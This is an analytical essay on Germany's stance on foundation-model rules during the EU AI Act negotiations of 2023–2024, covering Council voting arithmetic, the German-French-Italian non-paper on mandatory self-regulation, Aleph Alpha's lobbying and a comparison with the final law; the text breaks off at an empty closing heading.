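# Germany's position on foundation models in the EU AI Act negotiations, 2023–2024

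## The AI Act talks and how Germany decides its vote in Brussels

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, Germany joined France and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Although the final law contains binding rules for these models, Germany voted for it on 2 February 2024, after a dispute inside its coalition government of Social Democrats (SPD), Greens and Free Democrats (FDP).

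### From regulating uses to regulating models

The European Commission modelled the AI Act on product-safety law. Its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) sorts specific uses of AI into four levels of risk. It bans a few practices at the top level, such as social scoring by public authorities. Most of the duties apply to the next level, "high-risk" uses, which an annex lists by field (education, hiring, law enforcement, the courts and others). Providers of certain other systems, such as chatbots, mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining uses carry no duties. The level depends on purpose, so the same face-matching software can be free of duties in a family photo album and high-risk when police use it.

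A foundation model has no purpose in this sense, because developers train it on broad data and other firms then adapt it to many tasks. In an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, Jascha Bareis described such models as the main building block for more specialised applications. *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023) distinguishes the model from the "general-purpose AI" system, which may add ordinary software and a user interface. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that runs on the model GPT-4. The final law uses the term "general-purpose AI model" where the negotiators of 2023 mostly said "foundation model".

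In the summer of 2023 Die Linke, an opposition party in the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, asked whether a school that used ChatGPT in lessons could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. The Bundesregierung (2023), Germany's federal government, replied in printed paper 20/8179 that this depended on the concrete purpose. If the school used the system for one of the education purposes on the high-risk list, it would count as the provider under the draft of the time. A school might therefore have to answer for a model that only OpenAI had trained and tested, which is the practical argument for putting some duties on the developer. Opponents can reply that a developer cannot foresee every use, and that duties not tied to a use conflict with the law's approach of regulating by use.

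### The Council's text and the Parliament's

A law like the AI Act needs the agreement of both the Council, where the member states' governments sit, and the directly elected European Parliament. Inside the Council, national officials in a telecommunications working party did the detailed work. Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, ranks above the working party, and the ministers rank above Coreper. The Council presidency, which passes to another country every six months, writes the compromise drafts.

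The Commission's 2021 proposal contained nothing on general-purpose AI, and Kohn and van Neerven date the first calls to regulate it to August of that year. The Slovenian presidency added an article that kept general-purpose AI as such outside the law and imposed duties only when it was sold or used for a regulated application. The French presidency went further and attached duties to systems that might serve as high-risk systems or as parts of them. The working party discussed that text on 17 May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. ChatGPT's release half a year later, on 30 November 2022, brought urgency and public attention to a problem officials were already discussing.

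The Council settled its position, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022. Coreper had agreed on the text unanimously on 18 November, before ChatGPT was released to the public, and sent it to the ministers without changes. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would also apply certain requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI systems, though not directly. A later implementing act, a follow-up rule on which the member states would have the final say, would determine how the requirements applied, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. This text was considerably softer than the proposal that Kohn and van Neerven attribute to the Czech presidency, which led the last months of talks, to apply all the high-risk duties to such systems.

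Germany voted for the general approach and put a short declaration on record, *Statement by Germany* (Council of the EU, 2022). In it, the government supported the text, saw "some need for improvements" and referred to written comments it had sent on 8 November.

Article 28b of the Parliament's June 2023 text introduced the term "foundation model" into the draft and imposed duties on such models regardless of risk category. The Parliament also wanted providers of generative AI to disclose their use of copyrighted training data. Its text differed from the Council's both in strictness and in what it regulated. The Council had applied its rules to systems that might be put to a high-risk use and had postponed the details, while the Parliament applied its rules to the model itself.

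### The tiered approach and its collapse

The Council, Parliament and Commission reconcile such differences in a trilogue, a series of closed negotiations on the final text. At the session of 24 October 2023, a compromise on foundation models began to emerge, with lighter duties for all of them and stricter ones for the most powerful. This "tiered approach" suited many of the negotiators. The Parliament gave up its plan to treat all foundation models alike, and the stricter duties would fall mostly on companies from outside Europe.

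On 5 November the Spanish presidency put the idea into a draft, which Kohn and van Neerven summarise. All providers of foundation models would have to supply technical documentation on their models' performance and limits, and prove that they had complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in a public EU database, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Separately, providers who licensed general-purpose systems to other businesses for high-risk purposes would have to name the possible high-risk uses and give those customers the information they needed to comply.

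At this stage, the Council and the Parliament disagreed openly about who should define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the law's entry into force. The Parliament wanted them in the Act because so much depended on them. Such a dispute usually means that the parties have accepted the principle and are now negotiating the details.

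Four days after the draft, on Thursday 9 November, Germany, France and Italy objected in the Council's telecommunications working party to having any rules for foundation models at all. When the Parliament's negotiators met the Council side the next day, they ended the meeting, reportedly two hours early, because there was nothing left to discuss. Kai Zenner, who advised the German MEP Axel Voss, told IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%". By the following Wednesday he put them back at 50%.

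IAPP named only France and Germany as leaders of the revolt. Kohn and van Neerven describe Italy as supporting them, while Fortune (2023) reported that all three had "unexpectedly" rejected what the Parliament and other EU countries wanted. Both accounts link the move to worries about domestic AI companies. A joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" followed later that month.

The objection came when little time was left to reach a deal. The last trilogue of the year was due on 6 December, Belgium would take over the presidency in January, and Europe would elect a new Parliament in June 2024. Kohn and van Neerven thought a deal was needed by about February. Foundation models were also tied to two other disputes, one over biometric identification by the police and the other over how much of the enforcement should fall to Brussels rather than the member states. Dragoș Tudorache, one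 of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, said all three had to be solved in parallel and called foundation models the "most difficult".

### Why three large states needed a fourth

An objection in a working party could stop the talks even though it was not a vote, because the presidency negotiates on behalf of the Council and does not want a deal that the member states will later reject. The voting rule determined what Germany, France and Italy could threaten.

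Under that rule, the Council adopts a law when at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27) vote in favour and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. Opponents can block a law with 13 states of any size, or with at least four states that together hold more than 35% of the population.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) set the population shares for 2023 at 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy. Their combined 47.07% was well above the 35% line, and the other 24 states, with 52.93%, could not have reached 65% without at least one of them. But the Union's three largest countries would still have lost if they had voted against the Act alone, because a blocking minority needs at least four states.

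| States that do not vote yes | Share of EU population, 2023 | Do they block the law? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France, Italy | 47.07% | No, only three states |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.19% | Yes |
| France, Italy, Hungary, Austria | 32.65% | No, too few people |
| France, Italy, Romania, Netherlands | 36.69% | Yes |

If Germany joined France and Italy, any fourth state would complete a blocking minority, even Malta with its 0.12% of the EU population. Without Germany, this would be much harder. France and Italy held 28.48% between them and would have needed at least two more states with over 6.52% in total, which rules out most pairs of small countries. The shares hardly changed before the final vote, with the three countries at 47.08% in the 2024 figures (Council of the EU, 2023). Germany's choice therefore largely decided whether France could block the AI Act, although Germany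 could not block it alone.

Germany could not stay neutral by abstaining, because the Council counts an abstention as a vote against. It measures the yes votes as a share of all member states and of their total population, not of the votes cast. An abstaining state can also be the fourth member of a blocking minority.

### Who spoke for Germany

This rule is awkward for a coalition government, because Germany's representative in Coreper votes on instructions from Berlin that the ministries concerned have to agree on. When they cannot agree, Germany abstains by custom, though the EU treaties don't require it. This happens so often that diplomats in Brussels call such an abstention a "German vote". A minister who could never persuade the cabinet to vote no can therefore get much the same result by withholding agreement.

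The Economy Ministry under Robert Habeck of the Greens and the Justice Ministry under Marco Buschmann of the FDP shared the lead on the AI Act. Benjamin Brake, who headed the department for digital and data policy in the Digital Ministry of Volker Wissing, also FDP, described this arrangement to the Bundestag's Digital Committee on 15 November 2023, five days after the walkout. According to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 49. Sitzung* (2023), an extract from the minutes, he said those two ministries led on the Act while his own was responsible for the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, whose governments had just published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. He also assured the committee that the government spoke with one voice on AI regulation.

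The arrangement let the FDP influence Germany's position through two ministers. One shared the lead on the Act. The other, Wissing, had spent the autumn on a voluntary code for the same technology. He did not run the negotiations but could still object before Germany voted, as he did in January 2024.

### What the government had told the Bundestag

Kohn and van Neerven called the events of November a "sudden U-turn". Whether that description is fair to Germany depends on what its government had committed to before then.

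The previous government had taken no position on the Commission's draft because of the 2021 election, so the coalition started with only a general line. In an earlier reply to the Bundestag, the federal government named the coalition agreement as its guide. The agreement's wording offered something to each of the three parties. It supported the AI Act and a risk-based approach with several levels, and sought to avoid "ex-ante" regulation that hampers innovation, meaning duties that apply before a product reaches the market.

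Printed paper 20/8179, which the Economy Ministry sent on 25 August 2023, two months before the tiered approach took shape, is more specific. The government wrote that Germany's position rested on the Council's general approach and the improvements it had asked for in December 2022. Die Linke asked whether foundation models should count as high-risk systems. The government said it did not currently think so, because such models lack the concrete purpose that could put them on the high-risk list. It added that the general approach already dealt with their risks through its rules on general-purpose AI systems. It also said that the choice between that method and the Parliament's was a central subject of the trilogue, and that its own review was continuing.

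The government gave a similar answer on generative AI. A blanket high-risk label seemed inappropriate to the government, but it was examining requirements that would fit the particular features of these systems. The requirements had to be proportionate and workable along the value chain, and they must not cause *Innovationsattentismen*, meaning that firms hold back while they wait to see what the rules will be. Germany had used the same word about general-purpose AI in its comments on the draft in late 2022. The ministries were still coordinating on the Parliament's copyright proposal.

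The government already preferred regulating uses over models, and was already worried about investment, before November. In the August paper it did not promise to support duties for models as such, but it did not rule them out either. Die Linke had asked about the high-risk label, the heaviest category in the law short of a ban, and saying no to that left plenty of room for lighter duties. The events of 9 November are harder to reconcile with the government's reliance on the general approach. That text provided for binding requirements for general-purpose systems, and in August the government had presented it as the answer to the risks of foundation models. "U-turn" fits the change in the talks better than the change in Germany's stated position, which had been incomplete all along.

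In committee, the government still spoke in favour of some regulation. On 15 November Reinhard Brandl of the opposition CDU/CSU asked how it pictured rules for foundation models, having read in the press that it was resisting them alongside France. Anna Christmann, the Economy Ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups, called the position "very clear" and said Germany wanted to separate the development of models from their application. She said application belonged in the core of the AI Act. For development, she wanted regulation on transparency and some basic general information, and she said the Parliament had made similar proposals. She told Brandl there was agreement that there should be transparency rules, but did not say whether a developer who broke them could be fined.

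## The joint paper of November 2023 and the arguments over it

On Saturday 18 November 2023, nine days after their objection in the working party, Germany, France and Italy circulated a joint "non-paper", as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. A non-paper is an informal position paper without legal status. This one, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, is about two pages long. Officials from the member states were to discuss it the following Tuesday.

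### Who wrote it

Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU asked the government in the Digital Committee on 13 December who had written the joint paper. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the Economy Ministry, answered, "Well, France, Germany and Italy," according to the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 54. Sitzung* (2023). When he asked which ministry, she said the paper came from a meeting of the three economy ministers in Rome, which had prompted them to draw up a joint position. Klaus Meyer-Cabri, a head of department in the Justice Ministry, added that no single ministry had written Germany's part. He said the whole government had agreed on the text, and the three countries had then sent it to the Spanish presidency to influence its negotiating mandate.

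Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, describes an October summit, evidently the Rome meeting, where officials from the three countries met tech companies to discuss industrial cooperation. Afterwards Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". The ministers had therefore reached an understanding before 9 November, and the paper set out a position their officials had already acted on.

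Volker Wissing also claimed a part in it, telling the committee on 13 December that he had personally proposed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI to the G7 digital ministers, partly to prepare for the AI Act talks. The G7 drew up this code in its "Hiroshima process", named after the city that hosted its 2023 summit. Wissing preferred such a code because it sets the same conditions for competitors in different countries, and because he thought only global action could control the safety risks of AI. Brandl liked Wissing's views but saw no sign that they had reached the AI Act negotiations. The joint paper supports Wissing on this point, since the three governments proposed the G7 principles as a model for their own codes.

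### Models, systems and model cards

The governments endorsed the AI Act and its risk-based approach. They distinguished models from general-purpose AI systems and accepted regulation of the systems, because they thought the risks lay in how people apply AI. For foundation models, they opposed "instoring un-tested norms". ("Instoring" looks like the French *instaurer*, to introduce, so a French speaker may have drafted at least that sentence.) They did not explain "un-tested", but presumably meant that nobody had enough experience with legal duties for such models to know whether those duties worked. They proposed codes of conduct "in the meantime", which left room for legislation later.

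The governments wanted the codes to follow both the G7 principles and Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged providers of AI outside the high-risk category to adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily. Neither imposes any obligations. The mandatory element in "mandatory self-regulation" was the model card, a document that developers would have to write and make available for every foundation model.

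A model card would contain the information needed to understand how the model works, what it can do and where its limits lie. The governments gave four examples from current industry practice:

- the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training and a rough measure of its size
- the intended use and potential limitations
- the results of studies on bias
- red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find security weaknesses

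These examples are not a minimum list. The cards had to address "some level of transparency and security", and developers' own best practices would determine the rest. The governments did not mention training data or copyright, although the Parliament wanted disclosure on both.

They also opposed a two-tier approach, although on the previous page they had welcomed the Spanish presidency's efforts to find a compromise, and that compromise was a two-tier approach. They gave no reason in the text, but a Reuters report, which appeared as Euronews' *EU AI Act*, gave one: if the rules bound only the major providers, most of them American, customers might trust smaller European providers less and go elsewhere. Reuters attributed the distinction between large and small providers to the Parliament's June proposal, but that distinction emerged only in October.

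It is less clear whom the self-regulation would have bound. Reuters described voluntary commitments that would bind the providers who signed up to them. In the joint paper, however, all developers of foundation models "would have to define model cards", whether or not they had signed anything, and the governments did not say which law would oblige them. In December Brantner told the committee that Germany had never wanted to keep foundation models out of the law altogether, but had only wanted to let smaller developers rely on codes of practice. Her account is hard to reconcile with the joint paper, which proposed self-regulation for all foundation models and rejected the tiers.

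### From a reported breach to a sanction

Suppose a small company builds a tool for sorting job applications on a foundation model, then discovers that the model card describes a bias test the developer never ran. Under the joint paper, the company could report this to an AI governance body through a simple procedure. The body would then make the matter public without having to prove the breach first, because the governments wanted it to publish "any suspected violation". If the developer corrected the card, the case would presumably end there.

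If the developer did nothing, it would still face no penalty. The governments first wanted an observation period of unspecified length. Sanctions would become possible only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct breaches that others had reported. Even then, a sanction system "could" follow, after an analysis of the failures and an impact assessment. The EU would probably have needed new legislation to create one, and new penalties normally apply only to later breaches, so the developer in this example would probably never be penalised for the test it had invented.

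The process that could lead to sanctions also covered only breaches of transparency requirements, so a developer who openly admitted to hardly any security testing might never have triggered it. The governments mentioned reports from companies but not from researchers, consumer groups or individual users. The governance body could have looked for breaches itself, though the governments wrote only that it "could check" how developers applied the model cards.

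The three governments also suggested giving further mandates to the bodies that write European standards, the technical specifications that companies use to show that their products comply with EU law. In late November Germany prepared a further paper that gave these bodies a larger role. Brantner later explained to the committee that companies, consumers and other groups from different countries have to reach consensus on a standard, which she called "not entirely trivial". Standards can go into more technical detail than a statute, and the bodies can revise them without reopening the law, but legislators would have had less say over what a developer must do.

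### Risk in the model or in its use

"We need to regulate the applications and not the technology," Wissing told Reuters. The day before the December trilogue, Bitkom (2023), Germany's digital industry association, argued that the provider of a model cannot anticipate the model's many uses and so cannot effectively assess or reduce the risks. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, agreed that the law should concentrate on high-risk applications and the firms that deploy models in them. It also saw no criterion clear and durable enough to identify a class of models that are dangerous in themselves, and it considered a threshold based on the computing power used in training impractical and inflexible.

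Jascha Bareis responded in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that a bias or security gap in a foundation model can spread to many applications because the model serves so many fields. A single fault might affect a cancer-detection program, a writing tool for schools and a credit check. The companies that build those products did not train the model and may be unable to find or repair the fault.

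Bitkom's point is a strong argument against requiring developers to assess every possible use of a model. It is a much weaker argument against requiring them to document the model, test it for bias or protect it from attack, since they can do all of these without knowing the final use. The three governments accepted this when they gave bias studies and red-teaming as examples for the model card. They and their critics agreed that some tests should be done on the model itself, but disagreed about whether the law should require them.

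The German AI Association's members were divided. Those who developed models worried about new duties, especially on copyright. Many others were small firms that built on other companies' models, and without proper documentation they faced legal liability they could not manage. The association therefore sided with the three governments against tiers but asked for "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for model developers. It also supported the spirit of a compromise being discussed that would require developers to inform the firms building on their models. Its position was much closer to the Parliament's than the government's other allies in industry wanted.

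### Rules without sanctions

Bitkom rejected the idea that self-regulation meant having no rules. It expected companies, researchers and civil society to agree on requirements that could be quite specific, such as technical documentation or safety standards. These groups could also update the requirements quickly, whereas Bitkom thought rigid rules in the Act would soon be obsolete. Meyer-Cabri gave the committee a similar reason when he called models the "particularly dynamic" area of AI. Publicity may also work as a penalty, because most developers of foundation models sell to other businesses, and a public notice that a model card is false could drive away customers well before a regulator finished its proceedings.

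Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory "if there is no enforcement or sanction mechanism". He argued that tech companies had for years published ethical principles to escape legislation, and that the large platforms had taken responsibility for hate speech only after lawmakers forced them to. His claim that the proposal contained no external check was slightly overstated, since the governments had provided for a body that could examine model cards and for possible sanctions later. But he was right that at the start nobody would have had the power to punish a developer. Publicity can also deter a breach only if someone notices it, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer ran the tests it describes.

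On 28 November a group of AI experts sent the German government a letter of concern, which Bareis quotes. They warned that if the law no longer covered foundation models, "a weakened or failed AI Act would be regarded as a historic failure". The government could reply that it had chosen another instrument for these models rather than leaving them unregulated. The strength of that reply depends on how effective the instrument is, and the government had postponed any decision on sanctions.

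The Parliament's negotiators insisted on rules in the text of the Act. According to Agence Europe, Brando Benifei, who led for the Parliament together with Dragoș Tudorache, said on 15 November that the Act could instead leave the subject to a future AI council and to implementing acts, the follow-up rules that the Council had favoured in 2022. He added that "delegating is not the desired scenario". This fallback weakens the argument that self-regulation was needed to keep up with the technology, because implementing acts are binding and the EU can change them without amending the law itself.

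### The cost to European developers

In November Brandl told the committee that 73% of the large models came from the United States, 15% from China and very few from Europe. His party was in opposition, but the government shared this concern. Wissing said in December that he did not want Europe to become the most strictly regulated market. The German AI Association feared that high compliance costs, or a duty to reveal trade secrets, would put European developers at a disadvantage. A large American company can spread the cost of a legal department over far more customers than a European start-up can.

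That is a reasonable objection to the uniform rules in the Parliament's June text, but a weaker one to the tiered approach, which would have spared most European developers the stricter duties. Bareis added that if developers did not bear the costs of compliance and liability, these would fall on thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that used the models. Many of those were European too. The German AI Association itself expected poor documentation to slow the adoption of AI and shrink the customer base of European developers. The gains would go to developers rich enough to promise customers protection from legal claims.

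The governments reportedly rejected tiers because they expected customers to trust European providers less if the rules did not bind those providers. This reason also complicates their case, because it implies that rules can benefit a small company. Their position makes sense if a model card is cheap enough to produce and strict enough to earn trust. It is doubtful that customers would have trusted a card that nobody had to check.

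### Aleph Alpha and the national-champion charge

The German developer with most at stake was Aleph Alpha, a start-up founded in 2019 that had released a model called Luminous in 2022. Corporate Europe Observatory counts twelve meetings from June to November 2023 between the company and ministers or state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the entire government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl, a German campaign group, obtained lobbying papers in which Aleph Alpha argued that the law should regulate only the application of models. The company's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists AI regulation among the subjects on which it seeks influence.

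The government had its own reasons to be seen with the company. In April 2023 an internal Economy Ministry (BMWK) memo recommended "making the BMWK visible" in AI because of the wide media coverage. In November Habeck stood beside Andrulis to announce a funding round of more than $500 million, as Bergen recounts in *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement* (2024). In a statement published by Corporate Europe Observatory, Felix Duffy of LobbyControl said the government had "willingly opened its doors" to the start-up.

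These accounts show that the company had access to the government and that the two made the same argument. It is harder to show that the government got the argument from the company. The government had already expressed concern about investment in general-purpose AI in its comments of late 2022, before any of the twelve meetings. But it began opposing any legal duties for models in the autumn of 2023, while the meetings were going on, so the timing also fits the campaigners' allegations.

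Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, made a similar charge. He was about to chair an international expert panel that Britain had announced at its AI Safety Summit in early November, and Germany had nominated a member to it. On 15 November Joana Cotar, a member without a party group, told the Digital Committee that Bengio feared Germany, France and others wanted to wreck the talks on general-purpose AI. He suspected them of protecting national champions, in Germany's case Aleph Alpha. Cotar asked whether this was true.

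According to the Bundestag minutes, Anna Christmann of the Economy Ministry replied that Germany was trying to move the negotiations forward, and that it wanted a quick conclusion and the best conditions for those developing AI models in Europe. This was the government's position "and no other", she said. Her colleague Daniela Brönstrup confirmed that she had spoken with Bengio at the summit but did not say about what. Christmann's answer contradicts the accusation of sabotage but not really the one about champions. Very few companies in Germany were developing large models, so a policy for all of them was in practice a policy for Aleph Alpha and a handful of others. Christmann did not name Aleph Alpha or discuss its meetings with ministers.

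### What became of Aleph Alpha

Less than a year later Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build leading models. In late August 2024 it announced a new strategy centred on PhariaAI, software that helps companies and public authorities use AI models, including models from Aleph Alpha's competitors. It still developed some models, releasing two with seven billion parameters each as part of the new product, but these were small by the standards of the time.

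Andrulis told Bergen that a European language model was "not sufficient as a business model" and did not justify the investment, citing industry consolidation and the cost of computing power. In October 2024 he added that nobody yet had a working business model for building large language models, and that Big Tech was absorbing the world's talent, as Hersey reported in *Big Tech's dive into AI is to guard market heft* (2024). People close to the company also told Bergen of slow decisions and a heavy focus on German customers. Its 2023 sales were just under €1 million, against a forecast of €5.9 million. The celebrated funding round included only €110 million in equity. Another €300 million was a ten-year research grant from the foundation of the retail billionaire Dieter Schwarz, and the rest was revenue guarantees.

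The AI Act is not among these reasons. It had entered into force only weeks before the change of strategy, and its duties for models did not yet apply. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Andrulis had called the final version "fine" and praised the late improvements to it. His company's retreat is therefore little evidence of how much harm the Parliament's stricter rules would have done. But it suggests that the government had overestimated regulation as an obstacle compared with capital, computing power and sales.

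In July 2025 Aleph Alpha told the European Commission that it would sign the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. It left out the chapter on systemic risk, which concerns only the most capable models, as Bertuzzi reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* (2025). In September 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, announced a signed agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, subject to regulatory approval. The combined company will be called Cohere and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The companies publicly call this a merger, but a person familiar with the deal described it as a purchase by Cohere, according to *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026).

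According to the same article, Mistral, the French developer whose interests France had defended in 2023, had just raised €3 billion at a valuation of €21 billion. Mistral operates under the same law as Aleph Alpha and signed the code of practice too. Its growth shows that a European developer can attract capital under the binding rules the EU eventually adopted. However, those rules were milder than the Parliament's original text, and Mistral had lobbied to soften them.

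## How much of the German proposal survived in the law

The trilogue that opened on Wednesday 6 December 2023 ran for 22 hours before the negotiators took a break. IAPP (2023) reported that by early Thursday they had provisional terms on foundation models, but the dispute over AI in policing was holding up the talks. They reached a political agreement on the whole law on Friday 8 December. The compromise on models contains binding duties, two tiers and fines, all of which the three governments had opposed or wanted to postpone. It also leaves much of the detail to codes and standards, as the governments had wanted.

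### Duties for every model and extra duties for a few

*Article 53*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the law, lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give this documentation on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

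Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties, but not the copyright duties, if their parameters and architecture are public and they carry no systemic risk. The exemption was not a German idea. Franziska Brantner of the Economy Ministry told the Bundestag's Digital Committee on 13 December that the government viewed it critically, according to the minutes. She also said France interpreted the copyright rules differently from Germany, which may explain why the joint paper did not mention copyright.

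*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

### The threshold of 10^25 operations

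Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication, with numbers that can have decimal places. A chip that performs a quadrillion (10^15) of these per second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days.

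Engineers commonly estimate training compute at six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with seven billion parameters, the size Aleph Alpha released in 2024, would cross the threshold only after training on about 240 trillion tokens, many times what developers were using then.

Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP asked in committee which models were already above the threshold. Brantner answered that the government had heard of two, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. On that information, the stricter duties would at first have applied to no European developer. A year later, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) still said that only "a handful" of companies made such models.

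Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training begins, whereas a model's capabilities become clear only afterwards. But compute is a rough proxy for capability, because better methods let developers build equally capable models with less of it. Parsa Marvi of the SPD raised this in committee, citing the trend towards smaller models, and suggested user numbers as an alternative. Brantner replied that other criteria, possibly including user numbers, could also count.

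Under the final law, the Commission can classify a model below the training-compute threshold as having systemic risk. Annex XIII, reproduced online by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the number of users. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that it is an exception.

This arrangement also settled the autumn dispute over who should define the most powerful models. The Act itself sets a numerical threshold, as the Parliament wanted, and the Commission can change it through delegated acts, which are follow-up rules that do not reopen the law. In July 2026, the consolidated text still had the original threshold of 10^25.

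### The joint paper and the law compared

| | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final law | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers | None | Extra duties for models with systemic risk (Articles 51, 52 and 55) | Rejected |
| Model cards | Required for every model; developers' best practices determine most of the content | Required documentation with minimum contents (Article 53) | Changed |
| Codes | Take the place of statutory duties for now | Optional way to show compliance with statutory duties (Article 56) | Changed |
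| Standards | A possible further tool | Following them creates a presumption of compliance (Articles 53 and 55) | Adopted |
| Supervisory body | Could write guidelines and check model cards | Commission, through the AI Office, can demand documents and access to models (Article 101) | Changed |
| Sanctions | None at first, possible later | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) | Rejected |

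The model card survived in substance, since Article 53 requires much the same information. For ordinary models, the law still doesn't prescribe any particular test for bias or security, but it requires developers to document the testing they did. The joint paper may have gone further than the law on access. The governments wanted developers to make the cards available but didn't specify to whom, while the law entitles only authorities and business customers to the documentation. The public gets a summary of the training content.

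A false model card, which under the joint paper would at first have led only to publicity, can now lead to a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, or that answers a request for documents with incorrect or misleading information. It must first let the provider respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The law does not include the governments' proposal to publish every suspected violation. It does give business customers a formal right to complain to the AI Office, similar to the reporting procedure in the joint paper.

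The law kept codes but changed their function. *Article 56*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires them to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and to take account of "international approaches", which loosely reflects the G7 principles the three governments had wanted to follow. If no adequate code was ready by August 2025, the Commission could write binding common rules instead. That possibility gave developers a reason to cooperate that the joint paper would not have given them.

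### What Brantner and Brandl claimed

When the Digital Committee discussed the result on 13 December, the government had only fragments of the text. Reinhard Brandl of the CDU/CSU said that, as he understood it, large parts of the joint paper had not made it into the compromise. Brantner disagreed, saying the paper had made "a very noticeable difference" compared with the original positions of the Parliament and the Council. Klaus Meyer-Cabri of the Justice Ministry made a more modest claim, that the initiative had left one area less regulated than the Parliament in particular had intended.

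Comparing the law with the joint paper shows that Brandl was right about the main points. The governments lost on statutory rules for models, on tiers and on immediate sanctions. They did get the documentation they wanted, but it had never been in dispute because the Parliament and the Spanish presidency wanted it too.

Brantner's best evidence is the role of codes and standards. She told the committee that developers would first follow codes, which standards could later replace, and that this was "actually exactly the proposal" Germany had made. The sequence does match Germany's proposal, but the legal duties behind it do not. She also said that models would face only transparency duties, which is true of the lower tier but not the upper one.

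Her comparison with the Parliament's original position is weaker than it seems, because the Parliament had already accepted a tiered approach in October, before Germany objected. The final law is easier on most models than the Parliament's June text, but much of the relief for smaller European developers comes from the tiers, which their own governments tried to stop.

A fairer comparison is with the Spanish draft of 5 November, the text under negotiation when the three governments objected. The final law keeps most of that draft's duties. The main differences are in how providers can comply and in the removal of the general duty to submit to audits, although the Commission can still evaluate a model itself. The joint paper may have contributed to these changes, but Spain was also negotiating with the Parliament and 23 other governments. The paper may also have prevented something stricter.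 Brantner said the government had feared worse in the preceding weeks, but did not say what.

She claimed that Germany had never wanted to keep models out of the law altogether. That is defensible in a narrow sense, because a compulsory model card needs a legal basis and the AI Act was the obvious place for it. She also said it was important to Germany that the line between the two tiers could move with the technology, but less than four weeks earlier her government had opposed having two tiers at all.

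### The code of practice

The law called for a code of practice by 2 May 2025, and the Commission published it on 10 July. Thirteen independent experts drafted it with contributions from nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, researchers and campaign groups. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers of general-purpose models. A longer chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk.

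Signatories of that chapter commit to examining at least four dangers: loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but they must set measurable criteria in advance and normally have outside evaluators test the model. This arrangement is the closest the finished system comes to self-regulation, and it applies to the most capable models, which the law otherwise regulates most strictly.

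Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code, and Aleph Alpha signed in part. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta declined, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek did not sign either. A provider that doesn't sign keeps all its legal duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. If codes had replaced the law, as the three governments proposed, Meta might have been left with little more than a duty to publish model cards after it refused to sign.

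The European Commission says the AI Office will review the code at least every two years. This partly addresses the German argument that a statute cannot keep up with the technology, because the details can be updated without changing the duties. Drafting was still slow, and the code appeared eleven months after the law entered into force.

### Fines and the first investigations

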